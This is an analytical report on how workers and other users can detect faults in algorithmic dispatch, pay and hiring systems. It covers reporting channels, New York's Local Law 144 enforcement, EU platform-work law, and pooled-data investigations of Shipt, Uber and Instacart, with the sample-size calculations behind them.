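On average, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues expect an attack on 100 employees to produce 8 to 25 reports, including one within five minutes "with high probability". Their own counts suggest lower figures. Since 14,733 people received each email, 100 recipients would send about 6 to 17 reports, and the chance of at least one within five minutes would be between 43% and 82%. Within half an hour the chance would be at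 least 82%, which is still fast enough to protect many people. These are projections, because the company never sent the same email to everyone at once.

Lain and colleagues give the accuracy of employees' reports as 68%, but that evidently includes reports of the simulated emails, which were the majority. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters. At most 1,289, or 18%, were about malicious emails. The company could still act on a single report without overwhelming its IT staff, because software checked every report first and left them only about 1.5 cases a day to decide. A delivery company without such a filter would need a higher threshold or more investigators.

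The researchers found no sign that reporting faded over the 15 months. This is more encouraging than the short experiments on attention, but the employees had regular practice. Besides real phishing, each received a simulated email about every two months, and reports increased when two new ones went out in August 2020. Couriers who encounter one fault a year might behave differently. The total could also have stayed steady because new people started reporting as others stopped.

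Doing and colleagues found broadly similar results at a bank with about 60,000 employees. Around 500 people reported something each week from January 2022 to April 2023. Excluding simulations, about 34% of the reported emails were malicious and 45% were harmless. Reports of harmless emails rose around training and simulations, but a large simulation did not increase reports of malicious ones. An organiser who has just trained her monitors can therefore expect more false alarms and may need extra investigators for a few weeks.

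Neither workplace could calculate a hit rate for real attacks. However, Lain and colleagues traced employees' reports from the last five months of their study to 252 large phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Both these attacks and the simulated ones were broad, so the results offer little guidance on an attack aimed at a handful of people.

### Faults that reach only a few people

In the pooled-detection formula, n is the number of people exposed to the fault, which can be much smaller than the number recruited. Suppose a false map entry affects only orders to one housing estate, and three of the 50 couriers deliver there. Pooled detection is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, because the other 47 couriers never encounter the error. The three couriers also couldn't meet a threshold of four, even if they all noticed the error.

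Recruiting more couriers helps only if some of them deliver to the estate. Monitoring for longer may help, since three couriers who meet the fault every week for ten weeks have 30 chances to notice it. If those chances were independent, pooled detection would rise to 79%. They probably aren't, because a courier who explained the detour away in the first week is likely to do so again, and by the fifth week the detour is her usual route.

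The organiser should therefore estimate the number of exposed monitors for each fault on her list, on both the quietest and busiest shifts. If only 12 of her 50 monitors work on Sunday evenings, the pooled detection for a fault that occurs only then is 46%. Where fewer than about ten people would encounter a serious fault, she can lower the threshold to one report for that group, but she also needs a technical check that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault. Attackers who know about the scheme have a reason to affect few people.

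## Setting up a reporting channel that is safe and gets answers

A threshold for investigating works only if reports arrive and someone who can check them reads them. A company can lose reports at either point without realising it, because the inbox is empty both when the channel is broken and when the system has no faults.

### From the detour to the reply

The courier whose app has sent her through the industrial estate stops, takes a screenshot and fills in a form.

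| Question | Her answer | How the investigator uses it |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Tuesday, 15:42 | To find the job in the dispatch log |
| Where were you? | Leaving the station for the hospital | To look for other reports from the same street and hour |
| What did you expect? | The river road, as on most days | To learn what is normal for this trip |
| What happened instead? | A route through the industrial estate, about two kilometres longer | To compare the route with the rules and traffic data of that afternoon |
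| Screenshot | Attached | To check that the phone showed the route the server had sent |
| Did someone tell you about this first? | No | To count the report as independent |

The form should be available outside the courier app, for example on a web page or by text message, so that couriers can still send reports if the app crashes or an attacker has compromised it. Couriers should also be able to write in the language they use in the app.

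The report goes first to the dispatcher on shift, who can see within minutes whether the route is dangerous and whether other couriers are on it. A case owner, who should not be the manager who rates couriers' performance, then takes over. The case owner needs someone who can read the dispatch logs, the incoming traffic data and the history of changes to the settings. If an outside supplier runs the routing model, the contract must give the company the right to see the supplier's logs. Someone should save a copy of these records on the day of the report, before routine deletion removes them.

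The courier gets a case number at once, the result of the dispatcher's check by the end of her shift, and a written answer within two weeks. The answer should give details she can check. If it says "The council closed the river road from 15:10 to 16:30 to repair a water pipe", she may have seen the barrier or know someone who did, but she can't judge an answer like "No fault found". If the case is still open after two weeks, the case owner tells her so and sets a new date. Investigators who suspect an attack may have to withhold details, but they can still tell her whether to follow the app.

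Someone on every shift must also have the authority to stop the suspect part of the system without asking a manager whose delivery targets would suffer. Switching off the whole dispatch system would leave couriers without work, so people will hesitate to do it. Letting couriers choose their own routes for an hour while the app keeps passing on orders is easier. A pause that anyone can reverse also needs less evidence than a full investigation.

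### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, and its channel failed at several of these steps. Local Law 144 covers tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the web page where people can complain, lists three grounds: the employer used a tool without the required yearly bias audit, didn't publish a summary of the results, or didn't give the required notices. None of these covers a complaint that the software misread an applicant's CV.

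The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general information and complaints line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer they were reporting. The city didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

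DCWP also received "very few" real complaints and never checked whether 311 was passing them on, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives exact counts of two complaints in two years and three correctly routed calls out of 12. These counts fit the other accounts, but the lawyers and consultants who summarised the audit don't give them, so they need checking against the Comptroller's report. If the second count is right, the sample was so small that the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

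The Comptroller's auditors also repeated DCWP's own review of 32 companies' published bias audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the technical help available from another city office.

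All these figures concern compliance with the law. Neither DCWP nor the Comptroller tested whether the tools judged applicants correctly. An employer could meet all three requirements with a program that misreads foreign diplomas, or break the law by forgetting to post a summary for a program that works well. The 6% therefore describes how well officials reviewed documents and isn't an estimate of job applicants' hit rate as monitors.

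Applicants were poorly placed to monitor anything. The third ground for complaint is a missing notice, but an applicant who gets no notice usually doesn't know that a program scored her, so she can't know that a notice is missing. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, found that it did little for ordinary job seekers because the published information was hard to find and use. The study also warned lawmakers about relying on end users to hold companies accountable.

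Some invented numbers show how quickly complaints disappear. Suppose employers break the law in their treatment of 10,000 applicants. If 10% of the applicants learn that a program was involved, 5% of those suspect a violation, and 20% of those complain, the city gets

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 complaints

If three-quarters of the ten complaints were misrouted, two or three would reach the right office. Perfect routing would get all ten there, but that is still only one complaint for every thousand applicants affected. To get more complaints, the city would have to tell more people that a program is evaluating them and what the law requires.

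DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found.

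An organiser can test her own channel as the auditors do, by sending test reports through it. If the channel loses one report in ten, sending 29 gives her a 95% chance of seeing at least one go missing. She should send them at different hours and in different languages, and follow each one until the answer comes back.

### What New York has changed since

DCWP promised the auditors clearer instructions for filing complaints, training for staff across its divisions, and a record of each complaint from arrival to enforcement. At first it had little money for new work. At a budget hearing in March 2026, a deputy commissioner said that a complaint took six months to become an investigation. She also said that the proposed budget left no money for a web portal where workers could complain under new laws against unjustified account closures, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani’s Regulatory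 War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026).

The department's prospects have improved since then. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), and in September the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. More staff may not mean that a call about a hiring tool now reaches the right person, and repeating the test calls would be the simplest way to check.

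The city has also tried to stop companies from blaming their software. On 1 October 2026, DCWP and two other agencies declared that relying on an algorithm does not relieve anyone of responsibility for breaking the law, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Later that month, DCWP proposed a binding rule to the same effect. The mayor has proposed a law that would let workers sue companies themselves, even if the city ignored their complaints.

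A settlement with the delivery company DoorDash comes closest to participatory monitoring. In September 2026, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million after New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) accused it of underpaying delivery workers or paying them late. WilmerHale reports that DoorDash must also set up a monitoring system that includes a platform where workers can send trip details to DCWP without going through the company. Mondaq's *Landmark DoorDash Settlement Confirms NYC DCWP’s Aggressive Enforcement Posture* (2026) adds that the company must give the city detailed monthly reports until at least September 2029. The city's analysts should be able to compare a worker's account of a trip with the company's.

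The size of the settlement is a poor measure of software faults, because $83 million of it resolved a disagreement over how to calculate pay for time spent waiting between deliveries, according to CBS News' *DoorDash reaches $131.5 million settlement with NYC over delivery worker pay*. DoorDash attributed other errors to orders that crossed the city boundary, had several pick-up points or were cancelled, and said it had fixed the technical problems. A trip-by-trip comparison could catch errors like these.

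The city's own employees may also get a reporting channel. QNS's *Bills outlining civil service protections against artificial intelligence and discrimination* (2025) describes a bill that the City Council passed in December 2025 to create a task force on AI in city agencies and give staff a formal way to share their experiences. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A study can find existing problems, but it can't replace a channel that stays open for reporting new ones.

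### Retaliation and surveillance

A courier who reports a fault in the system is complaining to the company that controls her income. The company can close her account and may not have to give a convincing reason. According to Mondaq, one New York settlement with delivery platforms included reinstating as many as 10,000 workers. That figure covers account closures in general and doesn't measure how often companies punish people for complaining, but it gives couriers good reason to be careful.

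Software can also penalize a courier without any manager intending it. If she stops to fill in the form and then takes her own route, she arrives late, which lowers any score based on speed. Glovo's riders chose their shifts in order of such a score, so a rider with a few late deliveries could have missed out on a Saturday evening shift. The company should exclude any job with a report attached from the courier's score, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

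Leaving a courier's name out of a report does little to protect her, because the time and place identify the job she was on, and therefore her. Even without an exact time, a report from a housing estate where only three couriers deliver narrows the search to three people.

A union or another outside body can solve much of this by receiving the reports itself. It replaces the courier's name with a code and asks the company for the logs of every order in that district during that hour. The company may have to hand over 40 records instead of one, but it doesn't learn which courier complained. The outside body uses the code to send the answer back to the courier, who can build up a track record under that code without being identified. This takes longer than writing to the dispatcher, so couriers still need a direct line for anything dangerous. The outside body also needs someone who can read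 the logs, and many union branches will have to hire that person.

Reports about a wrong payment or a blocked account can't be anonymous, because someone has to know whose account to correct. Couriers who file these reports need legal protection from retaliation or a union willing to defend them.

The reports are also data about workers. A year of a courier's reports shows where she was, when she stopped, how often she ignored the app and which problems bother her. A company could use them to pick out slow or critical workers. Many platform workers already feel watched. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a report by the EU agency Eurofound in which over 40% described intrusive monitoring, limited autonomy and game-like incentives.

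A channel that collects only what the courier chooses to send avoids much of the danger. The form shouldn't switch on continuous location tracking or record the screen in the background. The case owner should store reports separately from personnel files, delete names once a case is closed, and cut customers' names and addresses out of screenshots. A written agreement should forbid the company from using reports in decisions about pay, shifts or dismissal. A technical audit can partly verify compliance by checking whether the performance software has access to the reports.

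### Pay and the shifting of responsibility

Suppose 50 couriers each work five shifts a week and spend one minute per shift checking the route. Paying them €12 an hour for those 250 minutes would cost the company €50 a week. Without pay, each courier would give up about four hours a year, a real loss for people on low incomes. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. In Human Rights Watch's own research in the United States and a dozen other countries, workers described spending 30 to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. A company that expects couriers to file reports while they wait is asking for more unpaid work.

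If the company pays a fee for every report, it rewards false alarms. A bonus for every confirmed fault, like the £10 in the heating study, may keep people attentive, but it gives them no reason to report something they aren't sure about. Paying for the time at the ordinary rate avoids both problems. The company can add the minute to every shift and pay for a few more minutes whenever someone files a report.

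Paying monitors doesn't resolve the more serious objection, which is that participatory monitoring makes the people a system harms responsible for finding its faults. The company chose the software, profits from it and can see its records. If it recruits couriers as monitors and then cuts its own testing, the couriers take over its work, and when something goes wrong the company can say that nobody complained. DCWP defended its own record in a similar way. Cunningham and Witt, who advise employers, warn them not to be reassured by limited enforcement, because violations are often found only in structured reviews.

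The objection holds for any scheme that replaces testing. It is weaker where couriers can see something the company can't, such as an open bridge that the map marks as closed. Without a channel, they would still have to take the detour and would have nobody to tell. Whether the scheme is fair then depends mostly on what the company owes them in return. Taking part should be voluntary, and the company should state in writing that it remains responsible for faults nobody reports.

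The company should also commit to answering reports and accept a consequence if it doesn't. Otherwise it can collect reports and go on assuming that its software is right, as the British Post Office did when postmasters reported false shortfalls in their accounts. One option is to decide overdue cases in the courier's favour. If a courier reports that a job paid 20 cents too little and the company hasn't shown otherwise within two weeks, it pays the difference. If she reports a false route, couriers may ignore that route until someone has checked it. The company then loses something by waiting, whereas under most complaint procedures only the person complaining does. The union can also publish the number of overdue cases each month, which costs little and doesn't identify anyone.

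### What EU law adds

In the European Union, some of these protections are becoming law. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers work that people find through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to Human Rights Watch, platforms must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system. They may not dismiss anyone by algorithm, track off-duty workers or predict who will join a union. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can also ask for a human to review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive requires the platform to reply in writing within two weeks of a request for review.

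The EU directive on digital platforms deals with retaliation. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) mentions protection from adverse treatment, a right to compensation and a duty to provide communication channels.

A directive is an instruction to governments, so a courier can generally use it against a private company only after her country has written it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did this by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), though Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow, so riders in Berlin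 may wait a long time for rights that Glovo's riders in Italy already have.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including systems that assign tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. An employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, monitor how it runs, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. New York needed six months just to turn a complaint into an investigation, and by then an employer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them.

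Anyone who believes someone has broken the EU's AI Act can complain to a national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant gets no right to see the system's records. The EU's whistleblower rules also cover people who report violations they learned of through their work. These rules ban retaliation and require companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. They protect only reports about breaches of certain laws, so a courier who reports just an odd route may not be protected.

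The table separates the rights that give someone information from those that only let her complain.

| Right | Information it gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of automated systems (Platform Work Directive) | How the systems monitor and evaluate workers | Whether they worked correctly on a given day |
| Consultation (Platform Work Directive) | Advance notice of new systems and substantial changes, for workers' representatives | Faults that nobody planned |
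| Human review (Platform Work Directive) | A written answer about one significant decision | Anomalies that aren't decisions about the worker, such as a false position on the map |
| Access to personal data (EU data protection law) | The courier's own data | Other couriers' data and the system's settings |
| Notice of a high-risk system (AI Act, from December 2027) | The fact that an employer will use one | Notice for couriers who have no employer |
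| Complaint to an authority (AI Act) | None | A right to see the evidence |
| Whistleblower protection | An acknowledgement and feedback | Cover for anomalies that may break no law |
| Notice and published audit summary (New York's Local Law 144) | The use of a tool and its overall results by sex, race and ethnicity | The reason for one applicant's rejection |
| Complaint to DCWP (New York's Local Law 144) | None | Any ground that concerns errors in the tool |

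A right to information can also fail in practice, as when Glovo told the striking rider that it had kept only contract and registration details. None of the rights in the table lets a courier have someone she trusts read the dispatch logs when she notices something odd. That requires the company's agreement, so a union negotiating a monitoring scheme should ask, before any courier files a report, for a named expert with access to the logs.

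## Testing a suspicion with pooled records

A union that can't have an expert examine the dispatch logs can still ask couriers for the records they hold. Payslips, screenshots and job histories from enough people can reveal a difference that no courier could see alone. To test a suspicion that something has changed, the union has to state it as a measurable claim, choose a comparison, collect records in the same way from everyone, check who is missing, analyse the records, and let the participants challenge the result.

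Suppose couriers on electric bikes believe the company has paid them less since an app update on 1 March. They can test whether they have earned 5% less per week since then than couriers on ordinary bikes who work the same hours in the same district. No record could prove or disprove the broader claim that "the app is cheating us".

The choice of comparison matters most, because comparing April with February would mix up the effects of the update and the weather. Comparing the two kinds of bike in the same weeks avoids this, but couriers on electric bikes may take longer trips, which could pay more or less regardless of the update. Records from before March help because the update can't have caused a gap that already existed in February.

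The couriers should write the claim down before anyone looks at the data. If they instead search the records for any group that seems to earn less, ten independent tests at the usual 5% significance level give them a 40% chance of finding at least one difference by luck. They should also ask everyone for the same records, such as every job from the same four weeks with tips listed separately, because people who choose their own examples tend to send the jobs that annoyed them.

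Even then, some people won't reply. Suppose the company hasn't cut anyone's pay, and half of the electric-bike couriers average €360 a week while the other half average €440. If 60% of the lower earners send records but only 30% of the higher earners do, the average in the records is €387 instead of €400. That looks like a 3% pay cut, and collecting more records in the same way won't correct it. The organiser should note how many people she asked in each group and how many replied, and compare those who replied with those who didn't on anything she knows about everyone, such as district and years of service.

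### Why one courier can't tell

Suppose a courier earns €400 in an average week, with a standard deviation of €80 from week to week. A 5% pay cut costs her an average of €20 a week. Half her weeks fall below €400 before the cut, and about 60% do after it. A bad week, or even a bad month, is therefore weak evidence of a cut.

The number of records needed in each group depends on how large the variation is compared with the difference:

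n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the aim of 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the cut if it is real. For the electric bikes,

n = 2 × 7.84 × (20 ÷ 5)² = 251

So the couriers need about 250 independent weekly records from each group. One courier comparing her own pay before and after the update would need about 250 weeks of records from each period, or nearly ten years in all.

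With only 50 records per group, the couriers would detect a 5% cut about 24% of the time. If they find no difference, they can't conclude that the company treats both groups equally.

Reducing the variation is usually easier than finding more people. Weekly pay depends on hours, tips and the weather, but pay for trips of the same length at the same time of day varies less. If the standard deviation for those trips is 8%, the same formula gives about 40 records per group.

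### More weeks from the same people

The 250 records have to be independent, and ten weeks from one courier are not. If she is unusually fast or works in a busy district, all ten of her records will be high. Suppose such lasting differences between couriers have a standard deviation of 10%, on top of the 20% variation from week to week. Then, with *m* weeks from each person, the number of couriers needed per group is

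2 × 7.84 × (10² + 20² ÷ m) ÷ 5²

| Weeks from each courier | Couriers per group | Records per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | 314 |
| 4 | 126 | 504 |
| 10 | 88 | 880 |
| 52 | 68 | 3,536 |

The organiser needs at least 63 couriers in each group, however many weeks of records each courier sends. Twenty-five couriers who each send ten weeks would provide 250 records, but the chance of detecting the cut would be only about 32%. An analyst who treated those records as independent would report far more certainty than the data justify.

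Repeated records are more useful if they also cover the time before the update. Each courier's later records can then be compared with her own earlier ones, which removes the effect of lasting differences between couriers. With ten weeks of records before the update and ten after it, about 51 couriers per group would be enough, as long as they kept the same hours and districts.

### Shipt's new pay formula

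Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it began replacing this with a formula it didn't publish. Workers noticed they were earning less, and Marketplace reported complaints that pay had fallen by as much as 30% in some cities. Workers began saving screenshots and copying them into spreadsheets, as the labour organisation Coworker.org describes in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*.

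Copying hundreds of orders by hand took the organisers many hours. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the program that researchers and organisers built to replace this work. Workers texted it screenshots of their pay history, and it read the figures and replied with their average pay and what the old formula would have paid. Organisers had asked for text messages because many workers didn't own a computer.

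The researchers could compare what each order paid with what it would have paid under the old formula. A $200 order would have paid $5 + $15 = $20, so a worker who received $17 for it had lost $3 under the new formula. Pay varied so much between orders, with a standard deviation of about 39% of the average, that detecting a 5% difference by comparing two sets of orders would have required about 950 independent orders in each set. The researchers could also use the old formula to identify which orders Shipt had paid in the new way. They couldn't tell from the date because Shipt switched workers over at different times between February and October.

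By October 2020, 201 workers had submitted 5,684 orders. The researchers removed inconsistent and unusually large orders, and workers who had submitted fewer than ten, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Average pay rose by $0.57 per order. The paper reports this as an 8% increase, although it is closer to 4% of the average payment. But about two in five workers earned less than they would have under the old formula (the paper gives both 41% and 42%), and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week. If the workers had checked only average pay, they would have concluded that the complaints were wrong.

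Nobody could explain why some workers lost and others gained. Besides pay, the researchers had collected only each worker's location, and the gains and losses showed no pattern by location. The program also misread some screenshots, for example reading $16 as $6. The researchers checked that base pay and tips added up to the total, but this couldn't catch a misread order value, which would make an order paid under the old formula look as if it had been paid under the new one.

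The 41% describes only the 140 volunteers, and workers who had lost money had more reason to take part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The result is good evidence that the new formula cut some people's pay, but a poor estimate of how many of Shipt's roughly 200,000 workers it affected.

### Uber drivers' data

In the UK, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Drivers noticed that their weekly statements no longer showed what passengers had paid. One driver who received £32 for a trip asked the passenger, who had paid £64. Others thought they were waiting longer for jobs, or suspected that turning down a job led to fewer offers.

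*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) investigated these suspicions with data-access requests, which use people's legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, made the requests for 258 drivers. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, and its replies together covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

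The researchers showed early graphs to 15 drivers and used their reactions to decide what to measure. A particular issue was how to define working time. Uber counts only time spent on a trip or on the way to a passenger, while a British employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting with the app on. Drivers called the graph that included waiting "the real line". From 2020 to 2024, average pay before costs was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's.

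After the change, Uber still kept 25% of the fare on average, as the company had said. But the median share rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Its share tended to be higher on expensive trips. Hourly pay, by the tribunal's definition and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records from both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

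Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and no group of drivers stayed on the old system for comparison. They also couldn't explain why 21 drivers did better. Those drivers had similar hours and experience to the others but accepted somewhat more of the jobs they were offered. This fits the suspicion that Uber offers less to drivers who refuse jobs, but it also fits several other explanations.

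Another finding, that pay had become unpredictable, is less well supported. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on later years. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average. But a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79% of the variation in 2023 pay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dynamic pricing had made older experience useless. Uber changed the contents of its data files in February 2022, which may partly explain these conflicting results. The change also prevented the researchers from calculating Uber's share of fares for the year before dynamic pricing.

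The drivers had volunteered through an organisation that helps people in disputes with platforms, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. They were also younger, with 58% under 40 compared with 32% of all private-hire drivers in London, though Binns and colleagues call the difference slight. A 2019 study of Uber drivers found that 52% were under 40, so the sample may be closer in age to Uber's workforce.

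### Different prices for the same groceries

Grocery shoppers on Instacart, an American delivery platform, had little chance of noticing that it showed people different prices. The company told retailers in its marketing that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". To find out, people had to look at the same products at the same moment.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests that the think tank ran in September 2025 with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In each test, volunteers selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets and took screenshots without buying anything. They chose collection from the store where they could, so that delivery costs wouldn't affect the prices. Four groups met by video call and got much the same results as the fifth,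 whose members were all in one conference room in Washington.

Almost three-quarters of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79. Totals for whole baskets differed by about 7%, and the report estimates that this could cost a family of four $1,200 a year. A family would pay that much extra only if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, as it said, most families would sometimes pay more and sometimes less.

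The researchers could use records from only 193 of the 437 people who submitted data. Some volunteers had trouble with the screenshots, and others had selected the wrong size of cereal or a shop in the wrong city. Losing these records hardly affects the main finding, because two reliable screenshots with different prices are enough to disprove the claim that everyone sees the same price, whoever took them. It could skew the estimated share of shoppers who saw the highest price, however, and that estimate may also be unrepresentative because everyone who took part had to be comfortable with video calls and screenshots.

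The researchers also tested whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained who saw higher prices, and found no significant differences. The result is consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned prices at random without using personal data, but doesn't prove it. With 193 people split into two equal groups, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers couldn't explain why some products had the same sale price for everyone but different "original" prices, which made the discount look larger to some shoppers than to others.

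When asked for comment, Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's published prices and added its own charge. On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced it was ending all tests of item prices. The New York Attorney General noted in a press release, *Attorney General James Demands Answers from Instacart about Algorithmic Pricing*, that shops and food brands might still test different discounts on different customers. Repeating the volunteers' test could show whether people still see different prices.

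In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and DoorDash, to explain how they set prices and, where relevant, workers' pay. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the agency wants to know whether pay offers depend on factors such as a driver's history of accepting jobs. The Uber drivers had suspected this but couldn't tell from their own records whether it was true. The orders are part of a market study and don't mean that any of the companies broke the law.

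In all three investigations, people measured the effects of rules a company had chosen. Each system may have been working as its owner intended, so the results don't show how well pooled records would detect an attack. An attack that lowered pay for one group would leave the same kind of difference in the records, but the attacker could stop before couriers had collected enough records to detect it.

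### Choosing how to collect the records

| | Data-access requests | Screenshots | Coordinated test purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Uber drivers' pay | Shipt workers' pay | Instacart prices, with baskets that nobody paid for |
| What they provide | The company's own records, sometimes over many years | What the app showed each person | Answers to the same request at the same moment |
| Differences between people's circumstances | Analysts have to adjust for them | Analysts have to adjust for them, unless they know the formula | The test removes most of them |
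| Main weakness | The company decides which data to send and how to label them | People choose what to send, and software can misread it | The results cover a few products on a few days |
| What they require | Legal help and patience | A phone, and a program or person to read the images | Exact instructions and a check of every submission |

For the electric bikes, screenshots are the best place to start, because couriers can send them the same evening. If the screenshots suggest a difference, data-access requests can provide a longer history, including the weeks before the update. Binns and colleagues warn that getting companies to reply often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The files can also lack essential information. Uber's files, for example, had no number linking a payment to a trip, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time.

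Coordinated tests are a good way to check what the app offers or displays. Couriers with both kinds of bike could stand outside the station with their apps open and record which jobs each of them gets and how much each job pays. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues distinguish this method, in which real users follow a script, from "sock puppet" tests, in which an auditor uses invented accounts to impersonate users. Couriers can help design either kind of test, but in a scripted test they can use the accounts they already have.

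Before choosing a method, the organiser should read the platform's terms of use. Uber bans drivers from asking passengers what they paid, so drivers could lose their accounts by joining a scheme that relies on those answers. Other platforms may forbid invented accounts or automated copying of data. Even if a court eventually finds a clause unenforceable, a courier could be without income until it rules. Data-access requests are safer because they rest on a legal right, although the company learns who made them. Binns and colleagues took legal advice about trade secrets and intellectual property before going ahead, and concluded that the risk of a challenge was low.

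Pooling also creates a privacy risk. A complete set of screenshots reveals the whole income of someone who works only for Shipt, and Uber's files can show where a driver has been over nearly ten years. Worker Info Exchange therefore processed the raw files on one office laptop that only a senior staff member could use. The researchers received data without names, and only the organisation or the driver could trace the coded driver numbers back to a person. The Shipt program compared a worker's pay with the local average only if at least ten others had registered in the same area. A courier scheme could adopt the same minimum and delete the original screenshots once someone has checked the figures.

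### Who runs the investigation

The workers in these investigations depended on outside analysts, which Calacci and Pentland call a major weakness of their project. They wanted to give workers a tool to use themselves, but when they published their results, no group had used it without researchers. Outside analysts may also care more about a publishable finding than about the couriers' question, or may leave when the funding ends.

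Employing the workers as researchers is one way to keep them in charge. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes an inquiry led by workers, in which 25 data labellers and content moderators from ten countries investigated conditions in their own workplaces. Each worker chose a question, collected evidence from colleagues and decided how to present it. The project paid each of them for 50 to 70 hours of work. They owned the results and decided whether to remain anonymous, and they could consult lawyers, union representatives and trauma therapists.

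The inquiry produced 21 works, including reports, podcasts and comics. Its method is good for finding out which problems matter to workers and what they think causes them, but it doesn't replace a statistical comparison. The organisers recruited people with experience of labour organising, who knew how to handle the risks. Such people are well suited to leading an investigation, but a courier scheme shouldn't collect pay records only from them, because they may not be typical.

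The Workers' Algorithm Observatory offers technical help that a worker-led inquiry may lack. According to Waag's *The Workers' Algorithm Observatory (WAO)*, it started in 2022, is based at Princeton University, and builds tools that let workers and their allies pool data and audit a system without the company's cooperation. A permanent organisation can reuse its software and experience, whereas a single union branch would have to start again with every suspicion. *FairFare* (2025) describes a similar project, a tool for pooling American ride-hailing drivers' data. Binns and colleagues report that the project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

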